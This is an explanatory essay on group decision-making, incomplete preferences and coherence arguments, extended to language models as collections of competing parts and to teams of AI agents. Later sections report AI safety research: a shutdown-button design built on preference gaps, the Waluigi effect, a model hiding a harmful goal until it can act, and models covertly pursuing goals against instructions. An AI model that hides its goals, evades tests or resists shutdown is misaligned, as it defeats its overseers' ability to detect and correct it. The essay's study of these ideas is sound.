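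### Why it helps to want the same thing

Worker ants rarely reproduce, so they pass on their genes mainly through the colony. They may disagree about which nest is best, but they have little reason to want a bad one. Jurors who all want the correct verdict are in a similar position, as are members of groups in experiments, who usually all receive the same payment. When the parts share a goal, their disagreements come mostly from errors, and independent errors tend to cancel out.

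Conflicting preferences don't cancel out in this way. If a thousand people held each of Ines's, Jonas's and Kofi's rankings, their majority votes would still form a cycle. A separate question is whose preference prevails when members of an animal group disagree. *Uninformed individuals promote democratic consensus in animal groups* (2011) finds that a minority with strong preferences can often dictate where a group goes, but that adding members with no preference returns control to the majority.

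Buyers and sellers want opposite things from the price. But a trade happens only if both accept it, and the price affects how they divide the gain without changing its size. Their rivalry therefore does little harm in a simple auction where trades affect only the people making them.

Groups can conflict with each other even when the members of each group share a goal. The psychologists Chester Insko and John Schopler found that two groups playing a prisoner's dilemma generally cooperate less than two individuals do. Each group may be choosing more rationally by the standards of game theory, but both end up with less than they would if they cooperated.

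Even members who want the same result may not want to work for it. *Democracy Under Uncertainty* calls this the free-rider problem in group decisions. If each juror is right 60% of the time, one juror's vote decides the verdict in a jury of three 48% of the time, when the other two disagree. In a jury of 101, it does so only about 1% of the time, when the other hundred split evenly. A juror in the larger jury who finds the evidence tedious has little reason to study it, and if all the jurors guess, the majority will be right only half the time.

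## Markets and committees in which every member has a veto

If Ines, Jonas and Kofi were all oligarchs, each with a veto, their committee would have no preference between any two plans for the plot and would keep whichever plan it had. It would violate completeness, so it could not be an expected utility maximiser. Researchers disagree about whether that would make it irrational.

### A committee that keeps its pizza

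Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes a committee of two, here named Pia and Max, who share a pizza and must both agree to any change. Pia wants pepperoni, Max wants mushrooms, and neither minds whether the other's topping is there. They will swap a plain cheese pizza for any other, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But Pia vetoes a swap from pepperoni alone to mushrooms alone, and Max vetoes the reverse.

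The dean who took Mr. S.'s money could not do the same to this pair. Any series of trades that left them with their original pizza and less money would include at least one trade that made one of them worse off, and that person would veto it.

No utility function fits the pair's choices, not even one that ranks pepperoni and mushroom equally. If the pair regarded the two as equally good, a small improvement to either would settle the matter. Suppose the pizzeria offers €1 back on mushroom pizzas. If the pair have pepperoni, Pia still refuses to swap, and if they have mushroom and the euro, Max still refuses to go back. A utility function would therefore have to give the same number to pepperoni, mushroom, and mushroom with the euro. But both members prefer mushroom with the euro to mushroom without it, so it would also have to give mushroom with the euro a higher number.

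Individuals also tend to keep what they have. Behavioural economists usually explain this by saying that people's preferences change with their possessions. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, proposes instead that the preferences are stable but incomplete. In *Economics without Preferences*, he suggests that people who can't compare two options may leave the status quo only when all their conflicting attitudes favour the change. He thinks this is sensible because arbitrary choices in such cases could damage goals people are sure about.

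Wentworth also claims, more generally, that if a composite has a finite number of options and its preferences contain no cycles, a committee whose members must all agree can represent them. Each member ranks the options in an order that respects every preference the composite has. Wherever the composite has no preference between two options, at least one member ranks the first higher and at least one ranks the second higher. The members then all agree exactly where the composite has a preference.

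Two lists are enough for the pizzas. One is cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both; the other is cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both. Mathematicians call the smallest number of lists that works the *order dimension*.

This doesn't show that a composite with such preferences really contains several agents. The members may be only a way of describing choices, like the multiple selves of Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler. Wentworth also left open what happens when the options are gambles, but Nau had already proved a closely related result in *The shape of incomplete preferences*. If preferences meet every condition on a standard list for choice under uncertainty except completeness, a set of expected utilities can represent them. Such a set is roughly a committee of expected utility maximisers, each with a veto.

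### What the vetoes cost

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a committee with vetoes passes up sure gains, and that its members therefore have a reason to sign a contract that turns them into a single maximiser. In their example, John and David have these utilities:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| **Mushroom** | 2 | 1 |
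| **Pepperoni** | 3 | 2 |
| **Anchovy** | 1 | 3 |

Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the swap to anchovy, so they keep the mushroom pizza. If he had allowed it, David would have vetoed the swap to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so keeping the mushroom pizza is a Pareto failure.

They could each agree to give up one veto, but whether that helps both of them depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose they can swap mushroom for anchovy on 20 evenings and anchovy for pepperoni on 60. If both give up their vetoes, David loses out, because he gives way three times as often as John. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a lottery when they sign the contract, in which John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one third.

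| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both keep their vetoes** | 20 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| **Both give them up** | 0 | 20 | 60 | 200 | 180 |
| **Lottery (average)** | 0 | 60 | 20 | 120 | 220 |

On average, the lottery leaves the number of anchovy pizzas unchanged and turns 20 mushroom pizzas into pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a lottery like this is available whenever a composite prefers one option to another and has no preference between some third option and either of them. If no such trio exists, a utility function can represent the composite's preferences. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because the members will keep making contracts until the composite behaves like a single maximiser.

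The contract has to be binding, because one of them will always regret it after the draw. If David has to give up his veto, he gets 180 instead of 200, and if he keeps it, John gets 80 instead of 100. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. That would make more sense if a designer or evolution had set their preferences in advance. If they disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no lottery that both want, although they might then be able to bet with each other or buy insurance.

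### Does any theorem require complete preferences?

None of the *coherence theorems* that writers on AI safety often cite proves what it is supposed to prove, that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a *dominated strategy*. Such a strategy leaves the agent with something worse, by its own standards, than it could have had.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit an expected utility function if and only if they are complete, transitive, independent and continuous. (Continuity roughly means that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.) Their theorem isn't about losses, and it doesn't show why preferences should be complete. "Dutch book" arguments show that an agent can suffer sure losses, but they restrict its beliefs, not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is about dominated strategies,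 but it assumes complete preferences.

Defenders of coherence theorems reply that a summary of a theorem needn't list every assumption. They add, correctly, that it is easy to prove that an agent nobody can pump for money has no preference cycles, but Pia and Max have no preference cycles either.

A money pump might still show that preferences ought to be complete. In a money pump as Gustafsson defines it, the agent knows in advance what choices it will face, so ignorance can't explain the loss. Suppose Pia and Max settle disagreements by tossing a coin instead of using vetoes. They have a hot pepperoni pizza, and someone offers to swap it for a mushroom one. Max wants to swap and Pia doesn't, and the coin favours Max. They are then offered a cold pepperoni pizza for the mushroom one. Pia prefers even cold pepperoni to mushroom, Max doesn't, and this time the coin favours Pia. They end up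 with a cold pepperoni pizza when they could have kept the hot one, which they both prefer.

Vetoes would have prevented this, but so would a rule against accepting anything the pair like less than an option they have already turned down. They gave up a hot pepperoni pizza, so under this rule they can't accept a cold one, and they keep the mushroom. The rule doesn't make them act against their preferences, since as a pair they have no preference between mushroom and cold pepperoni. It could do that only if every remaining option were worse than the hot pizza, and a pair who had foreseen this would never have given the hot pizza up.

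*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) applies this idea to whole plans. The agent rules out any plan that it likes less than another available plan, and picks freely from the rest. John and David have three plans: keep the mushroom pizza, swap once for anchovy, or swap twice for pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they rule out keeping the mushroom and may choose either of the other plans. The paper proves that an agent with incomplete preferences that plans this way never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even if it is uncertain about the future. But a plan may not be enough for two separate people. Once they have the anchovy, David would rather stop, so John needs a promise he can rely on that David will agree to the second swap.

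Real agents may rarely know which trades are coming, but they can treat a swap as a gamble. If there is a 60% chance that someone will offer pepperoni for the anchovy, and David promises to accept, swapping the mushroom is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 to John and 2.4 to David, so both should agree to it. If the chance is only 40%, the swap is worth 1.8 to John, who would rather keep the mushroom. They then disagree, but neither swapping nor keeping it is a sure mistake.

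Agents who don't look ahead may not benefit from completing their preferences. Suppose Pia and Max must choose a small pepperoni pizza or a small mushroom pizza every evening. On half the evenings, they can later exchange a mushroom pizza for a large pepperoni one. On the other half, they can later exchange a pepperoni pizza for a large mushroom one. If they always choose pepperoni, then half the time they end up with a small pepperoni pizza when they could have had a large one. They do no better if they always choose mushroom or toss a coin.

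### Do the gaps close over time?

This dispute matters to some AI researchers because Elliott Thornley has proposed using gaps in preferences to build an AI system that shuts down without resisting when someone presses a button. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, the system would have a reason to close those gaps. The planning rule might also close them gradually, since each option the system turns down restricts what it may choose later.

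*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. The paper argues that following the rule never adds a preference if the agent knew all its possible choices from the start. If unexpected options appear, the rule can make the agent behave as if it had filled some gaps in its preferences, but only a limited number of them.

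In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic objects that the agent fully completes its preferences at the first step, when it picks a plan. This is partly a disagreement about words, since both sides accept that the agent will stick to its plan. The proofs seem to show that an agent who plans ahead can have incomplete preferences without being worse off for it, but not that it has a reason to keep them. An agent that has no preference between hay and water loses nothing, by its own standards, if it comes to prefer hay.

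### Pressure towards coherence

Another objection is that coherence is an empty requirement, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that lies on the ground twitching maximises a function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence depends on what an agent wants as well as on what it does. She imagines two couples in parked cars. The first couple are happy where they are. The second are arguing, because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but the arguing couple will probably resolve their conflict and drive off. They are a committee in which each member has a veto, and if both would rather toss a coin than stay parked all day, they have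 the same reason to make a deal as John and David.

In another of Grace's examples, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. If the assistant cares about the user's money, it has a reason to change how it chooses. If it doesn't change, its makers have a reason to change it, and a more coherent competitor may replace it.

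Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Some repairs also fail. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, finds bananas and oranges equally good, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, so it lowers its opinion of oranges until it likes them only as much as pears. Its preferences still form a cycle, because it now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to oranges, and pears to apples. Grace suspects that repairs like this are less common than successful ones, but she isn't sure.

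### Who holds the peppers

Wentworth became interested in vetoes because he wanted to know what utility function a financial market has. Traders can refuse any trade, so a market works like a committee with vetoes. The market is hard to exploit, but it may have no utility function over its total holdings.

Suppose a market consists of Vera, who would trade up to 4 peppers for a mushroom, and Tom, who would trade up to 2. They have 12 peppers between them, and an outsider offers a mushroom for 3 peppers. If Vera has all the peppers, she accepts. If Tom has them all, he refuses, and Vera has nothing to trade. Someone who sees only the total of 12 peppers will think the same market has made opposite choices.

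One reply is that the market has preferences about who gets what, not just about totals. "Vera has 12 peppers" and "Tom has 12 peppers" are then different situations, so the choices don't conflict. But this leaves gaps in the market's preferences. Suppose one deal would take 1 pepper from Vera and give Tom 2 mushrooms, and another would take 2 mushrooms from Tom and give Vera 3 peppers. Vera vetoes the first and Tom vetoes the second. If they accepted both deals, Vera would gain 2 peppers and Tom would lose nothing. She could then give him one pepper, leaving both better off.

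People who think that rational agents combine into a larger rational agent expect Vera and Tom to find a way to make that payment. In some cases they wouldn't need a payment. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the next deal will give Vera €1 million and cost Tom €1, or the reverse. If they agree before the toss to accept either deal, each has an expected gain of almost €500,000.

Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists who believe that markets have gaps in their preferences. They argue that a third party should be able to charge a fee for arranging contracts that close the gaps, so these economists should be making a lot of money this way. But drawing up and enforcing contracts costs money, so some gaps may not be worth closing. The argument is even harder to apply to the body, because its organs compete for energy but have no obvious way to make side deals.

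### One consumer who stands for everyone

Macroeconomists often treat all the consumers in a country as one person, the *representative consumer*, who maximises a utility function and buys everything those consumers buy. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this is unjustified and often misleading, because a group of rational consumers need not behave like a single rational consumer.

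Suppose Lena and Hugo each have €12 to spend on bread and wine. Lena buys up to six bottles of wine and spends anything left over on bread. Hugo buys up to six loaves and spends anything left over on wine.

| | Lena buys | Hugo buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bread €1, wine €2** | 6 bottles | 6 loaves, 3 bottles | 6 loaves, 9 bottles |
| **Bread €2, wine €1** | 3 loaves, 6 bottles | 6 loaves | 9 loaves, 6 bottles |

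When bread costs €1 a loaf and wine costs €2 a bottle, Lena and Hugo together spend €24 on 6 loaves and 9 bottles, although 9 loaves and 6 bottles would have cost only €21. After the two prices are swapped, they spend €24 on 9 loaves and 6 bottles, although their previous purchases would now have cost only €21. Lena and Hugo each have consistent preferences, but a single person who made both combined purchases would not.

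In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that the rationality of individual consumers puts almost no restrictions on their total demand. Demand doesn't jump when prices change slightly, it depends only on relative prices, and its total value matches what consumers can pay, but otherwise it can follow almost any pattern. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch later showed that this is true even if everyone has identical tastes and almost identical incomes. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that if the representative must also have the same kind of preferences as the people represented, individual utility functions must be linear in what people receive, which is a very strict condition.

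Sometimes a group's purchases match those of one rational person, called the representative consumer. Even then, Kirman points out, the representative may prefer one situation to another when every real consumer prefers the reverse. *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison 1997) gives an example with two consumers who have equal incomes. When the price of one good doubles, each needs 75% more income to be as well off as before, but their representative needs only 12% more. If a government doubled the price and raised everyone's income by 40%, the representative would be better off and both real consumers would be worse off.

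This can happen because economists calculate the representative's compensation from the group's total purchases. The more of a good people are still buying, the more extra income they need to offset each small rise in its price. Jerison's consumers buy much less of the good if they become even slightly worse off, and partway through the price rise one of them needs slightly more compensation than the other. If both get the average amount, that consumer gets too little and cuts back. Total purchases drop, so the representative seems to need less compensation for the rest of the rise, and eventually both consumers get too little.

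The representative has complete and transitive preferences, but it can rank two options the opposite way from everyone it represents. Pia and Max's committee never makes a swap that either of them dislikes, although its preferences are incomplete.

Jerison's example depends on unusual tastes, since both consumers buy less of the other good as they grow richer. In the first example of this kind, from his 1984 working paper, less than 0.5% of total income would have brought the representative into agreement with the real consumers. When he tried the sort of preferences macroeconomists usually assume, the real consumers needed at most about 3.4% more than their representative.

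## A single language model as a collection of competing tendencies

A *language model* is a program that writes text one piece at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next word (or part of a word) and draws one according to those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict text by millions of people who disagree about many things. They then adjust it using feedback from many raters, who may also disagree with each other. The developers are putting one imaginary author in place of many real ones, much as economists use a representative consumer in place of millions of real people.

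The finished model can write like a nurse, a tax lawyer or a swindler, and its answers in one conversation may contradict those in another. Neither is strong evidence that it contains several subagents. A novelist can write convincing lines for a murderer without any part of her wanting to kill, and a system with a single purpose can work against itself when its computation is limited, as the two-muscled fish did. To establish that a model has subagents, researchers would have to identify parts with goals of their own and show that those parts together produce what the model writes.

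### Parts as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) works out how such parts would behave if they existed. In this theory, a part is a probability distribution over what the model might write next. Its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so its welfare is highest when the model writes the text to which the part gives the highest probability.

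Parts can combine their probabilities in two ways. A *linear pool* takes a weighted average. A *logarithmic pool* takes a geometric average, which multiplies the probabilities and which Dietrich recommends for combining beliefs. Logarithmic pooling also suits language models, because most of them score each possible word and convert the scores into probabilities in such a way that adding scores multiplies the probabilities.

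Suppose a model has to finish the sentence "Tonight we're having…" and the only possible endings are pasta, steak and tofu. It has two equally weighted parts, a steak-lover and a vegan.

| | Pasta | Steak | Tofu |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steak-lover** | 0.6 | 0.3999 | 0.0001 |
| **Vegan** | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.3999 |
| **Linear pool** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Logarithmic pool** | 0.979 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

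The steak-lover's welfare is about −0.51 if the model writes "pasta", −0.92 if it writes "steak" and −9.21 if it writes "tofu". If the steak-lover alone determined the ending, its expected welfare would be about −0.674. Under the logarithmic pool, its expected welfare rises to about −0.605, and the vegan's rises by the same amount. Nearly all the probability goes to pasta, because both parts rate it the most likely ending and each gives almost no probability to one of the other two. Under the linear pool, each part's expected welfare falls to about −2.33, because a fifth of the time the model writes the ending to which that part gives almost no probability.

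Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never make one part better off without making another worse off. A part's gain from joining a pool equals the uncertainty of its own distribution, minus the uncertainty of the pool, minus a penalty for how far the two differ. A part can therefore gain only if the pool is less uncertain than the part's own distribution. A linear pool is an average of the parts' distributions, so its uncertainty is at least the average of theirs, and it can't be less uncertain than all of them.

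With only two outcomes, a logarithmic pool can't make every part better off either. Suppose the model is choosing between writing "pasta" and "steak", and its two parts give "pasta" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Both parts are better off the more often the model writes "pasta". The pool gives it a probability of about 0.79, which is better for the second part and worse for the first. If one part had favoured "steak", the pool would have left both worse off.

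With three or more outcomes, every part can gain in groups of any size, but in some groups no choice of weights lets every part gain. A part that gains may consist of smaller parts, some of which lose, just as a political party can benefit from joining a coalition government while one of its factions does not.

Lee and colleagues also apply the theory to the *Waluigi effect*, named after Luigi's nasty counterpart in Nintendo's video games, in which training a model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit hostile behaviour. Suppose developers give more weight to a benevolent part but keep the model's overall behaviour close to what it was. Some opposing part must then gain weight to offset the change, unless parts that resemble the benevolent one lose weight. This result depends heavily on the assumption that overall behaviour stays nearly the same, but developers who train a model to be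 helpful usually want to change its behaviour.

They also prove that, for the same small overall change, bringing out the hostile part and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than strengthening the benevolent part alone. They offer this as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found such parts in any particular model.

### Does a part want what it predicts?

Predicting something is different from preferring it, since a weather forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance may still hope for sunshine. Lee and colleagues treat a language model's predictions as its preferences because the model acts by drawing from those predictions, and because training pushes it to maximise the logarithm of a probability. But that probability is the one the model gives to text that people wrote, so this training doesn't reward the model for writing whatever it considers likely. Developers also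 use reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for results such as correct answers.

The assumption matters a great deal in the dinner example. If the steak-lover wanted what it predicts, it would do best by writing "pasta" every time. Its welfare would then be −0.51, which is higher than in the pool, and it wouldn't need the vegan's help. By its own standard, the steak-lover made a mistake in leaving itself a 40% chance of steak, and the pool helps mainly by correcting that mistake.

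The theory doesn't help to identify the parts either. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of different parts. A model that gives heads and tails equal probability could be pooling two parts that give heads probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, or two that give it 0.9 and 0.1. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler's inner selves had the same weakness, since enough of them could fit any set of choices. Lee and colleagues accept that their parts may not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model.

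### Wrong goals or a hot mess

Even without knowing a model's parts, researchers can ask whether its behaviour fits a single goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) began with a small survey of scientists. Four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, famous people, organisations, and animals and other organisms. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and a different six ranked it by coherence, roughly how well a single fixed goal could explain each entity's behaviour. In every category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein named this pattern the hot mess theory of intelligence and took it as a reason to worry less about AI systems that single-mindedly pursue the wrong goal.

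The survey measured opinions, and the judges often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein notes that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but harder for people to understand. A less coherent agent can still do harm. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the post that reported the survey, reads its argument as assuming that an agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. But people hunt animals that the survey's pattern suggests are more coherent than people.

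Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2026) measured models' errors directly in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They divide error into *bias*, which stays the same across attempts, and *variance*, which changes. They define incoherence as variance's share of the total error.

Suppose a model writes a program, and a test scores it 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. If the model passes on 80% of its attempts, its average squared error is 0.2. Its average score is 0.2 below perfect, so bias accounts for 0.2² = 0.04 of the error and variance for the other 0.16. Its incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 80%. A worse model that passes on only 20% of its attempts has an error of 0.8, of which 0.64 is bias, so its incoherence is 20%. For a pass/fail test like this, incoherence is the chance that a model would pass on another try after failing once.

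Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all available by mid-2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. When a model reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of its error. Longer attempts at the same question were also more erratic than shorter ones, though about as accurate, so the pattern can't be entirely due to harder questions taking longer.

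Model size had no consistent effect on the share of errors due to variance. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall. Variance's share of those errors fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks came closer to the right point on average, but their variance fell much more slowly than their bias.

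Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about systems that are trained on a badly chosen goal and pursue it consistently.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post about research published by the AI company Anthropic, objects that measuring incoherence as a share of error reveals little about harmful goals. By this measure, a broken model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly coherent. A model with tiny errors would be very incoherent if its bias were even smaller, and in the programming example the better model is also the more "incoherent" one.

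The measure also has little to do with whether preferences are consistent with one another. A student whose choices always followed May's circle would show no variance, while a good rock-paper-scissors player needs to vary their moves a lot to stay unpredictable.

Hägele and colleagues reply that they are studying what errors look like, not how common they are, and they revised their blog post to make this clearer. They also argue that a model with a secret harmful goal would keep causing the same kind of harm, which would count as bias. That is true if the harm appears in the tests. But a model hiding its goal could behave well until it had a chance to act on it, in which case neither the bias nor the variance measured in the tests would reveal the goal.

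The measure also combines failures with different causes. A model that deletes the wrong files may have lost track of an instruction it read much earlier, failed to check what the files were, or considered everything relevant but given too little weight to the harm. Researchers could separate these cases by repeating the instruction just before the decision, or by prompting the model to check the files before deleting them. Hägele and colleagues agree that describing complex incoherent behaviour in more natural settings remains an important problem.

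Combining several attempts reduces variance, just as a majority vote reduces independent errors in a jury. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, doubling the number of answers roughly halved the variance and left the bias unchanged. Averaging can't undo an action a model has already taken, such as deleting files.

### Do preferences become more coherent with scale?

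The evidence from models' preferences looked more favourable to coherence at first. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and counted how often the choices among three outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time. A utility function also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'.

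Those choices were hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, but cut off the longest tasks early. When the options were questions to answer, more capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. But some models tend to pick whichever option is in a certain position, which also produces cycles. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60. For a set of professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

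Wang and colleagues think the unfiltered results are more representative, because a model whose choices are circular is incoherent whatever the reason. That seems right for judging whether somebody could exploit the model, but circular choices that come from a habit of picking the first option don't show a conflict between parts with goals.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. To test whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases, they wrote weaker and stronger versions of outcomes from Mazeika's list, making 100 ladders of seven steps each. A ladder might run from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. If a model prefers easing the disease to some other outcome, it should prefer curing the disease to that outcome too.

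They compared every step of the ladder with 30 other outcomes and counted how often the model's preference for the ladder stayed the same or strengthened all the way up. The table gives the results for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Nano** | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| **Mini** | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| **Standard** | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning improved consistency at every size, and the middle-sized model was the most consistent with or without it. The test is strict, since one small dip among seven steps counts as a failure, but the result is still good evidence that scale alone doesn't make preferences coherent. The benefit of reasoning is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding that a larger reasoning budget made most models slightly less erratic. Models were more erratic on attempts that ran longer than usual for the question.

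Other tests give mixed results. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), models compared long answers to the same question, and their preferences formed cycles at rates ranging from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether eight models changed their choices as penalties such as shutdown or deletion became more severe. Of 48 combinations of a model and a type of trade-off, it found meaningful coherence in only 5 and no detectable trade-off in 26. Those 26 are weak evidence of incoherence, because a model indifferent to shutdown would also have no reason to change its choices.

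### One ranking or several?

A model made of several consistent parts could still choose in circles, as Ines, Jonas and Kofi's committee did. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) call the view that a model is made of such parts the "parliament of thoughts". They had seven models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

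In nearly all the cases Chawla and colleagues tested, random errors around a single ranking could not explain the inconsistencies, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. They then tried a statistical model in which each answer comes from one of up to five rankings, drawn at random. This model predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, and it helped most with the half-lives and the car dilemmas.

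A single ranking, which favored children and pregnant women, was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers to the car dilemmas. Describing people's answers to the same dilemmas took three rankings. The most common, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma's. Another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives over children and pregnant women.

But several models also seemed to have more than one ranking of city populations, which don't depend on values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking put Denver 41st out of 50 cities, while two of its others put Denver third. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion. If confusion can produce several rankings of cities, it may also produce several rankings of whom to save, even without several sets of values. The method also can't fully distinguish multiple rankings from errors that affect related items together.

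*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging for the parliament view. The researchers asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs violated seven principles, such as loyalty and fairness, at six levels of severity, and each pair appeared in both orders. This gave 60 sets of choices. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model rather than estimating it by asking repeatedly.

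The more likely answers formed a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but the model gave all of those answers a probability of at least 90% in only 8 sets. Only 13 sets could have come from a mixture of transitive rankings, the pattern Regenwetter and his colleagues had tested for in people. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

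These problems largely disappeared when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models then had a single ranking and passed the test for a mixture, but the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. Averaging can easily turn failing sets into a pass. To pass the test for a mixture, the percentages for the three steps of a circle must total between 100 and 200. Suppose they total 270 with the options in one order and 90 in the other. Both sets fail, but their average of 180 passes.

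The models had a harder test than Regenwetter's human subjects. His team had only a limited number of choices from each person, so they allowed for chance. Wasson and colleagues knew the models' exact probabilities and could count even a slight excess as a failure. They also had the models answer without reasoning first, and reasoning made every size of GPT-5.4 more consistent in the ladder experiment.

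## Teams of AI agents working on one task

An inconsistent language model can still be useful if something else checks its work, which is one reason developers combine several. An *AI agent* is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It takes an action, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending a message, then uses the result to choose what to do next.

### How a team divides the work

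Suppose Priya asks a team of agents whether her company should buy a smaller rival. A supervising agent, or *orchestrator*, splits up the question. It has one worker agent read the rival's accounts, another search the news and a third estimate what a merger would save. Each worker has its own *context*, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. This context holds the worker's instructions and whatever it has read so far. The workers send back short reports, and the orchestrator merges them into one answer.

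The workers can run at the same time, and none has to fit the whole job into its limited context. But the first worker may read 300 pages of accounts and send back a half-page summary. If it leaves out a lawsuit mentioned in a footnote, nothing in the summary would prompt the orchestrator to check for it.

Some teams have no orchestrator. Either their workers criticise one another's drafts until they agree, or the workers never communicate and a program combines their answers.

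### Is the orchestrator like an employer?

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that an orchestrator stands in the same relation to its workers as Olga does to Rafael, because the workers have information that the orchestrator lacks and may have different goals. Where both conditions hold, Rauba et al. expect *agency loss*, a gap between what the orchestrator wanted and what the team does.

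They defend the first premise by arguing that full information would require the orchestrator to read every page, tool call and reasoning step of every worker, which could easily overfill its context. Even that record would leave out the calculations inside each model, and a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

This premise is true of most teams, but a worker's information is less private than an employee's. Olga cannot replay Rafael's month, but Priya can log every page a worker opened, or give a second worker the same instructions and compare the reports. The orchestrator could therefore often find out what it doesn't know by doing extra work. Rauba and colleagues reply that if checking took no work, there would be little reason to delegate. That seems right, so the size of the problem depends on how easy checking becomes.

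The second premise is more doubtful. The orchestrator and its workers are often copies of one model and have no careers to protect. Rauba and colleagues point to tests in which models covertly pursued goals that conflicted with their instructions, but most of these tests set a model against people, not a worker against an orchestrator.

Goals can also diverge simply because instructions are incomplete. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the reward that developers use to train a model with an employment contract, since neither can specify everything the designer wants. An orchestrator's instructions have the same gaps. If the orchestrator tells the third worker to find savings, the worker may list every saving it can think of and ignore the cost of redundancies. The worker is following a narrow instruction rather than a secret plan, much as Rafael neglects his customers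 when Olga pays him only for sales.

### Remedies when nobody is paid

Olga can pay Rafael a commission, but an AI worker has no obvious use for one. Developers reward models during training, before the job begins. Those rewards shape the worker's habits but give it nothing to gain from doing Priya's task well.

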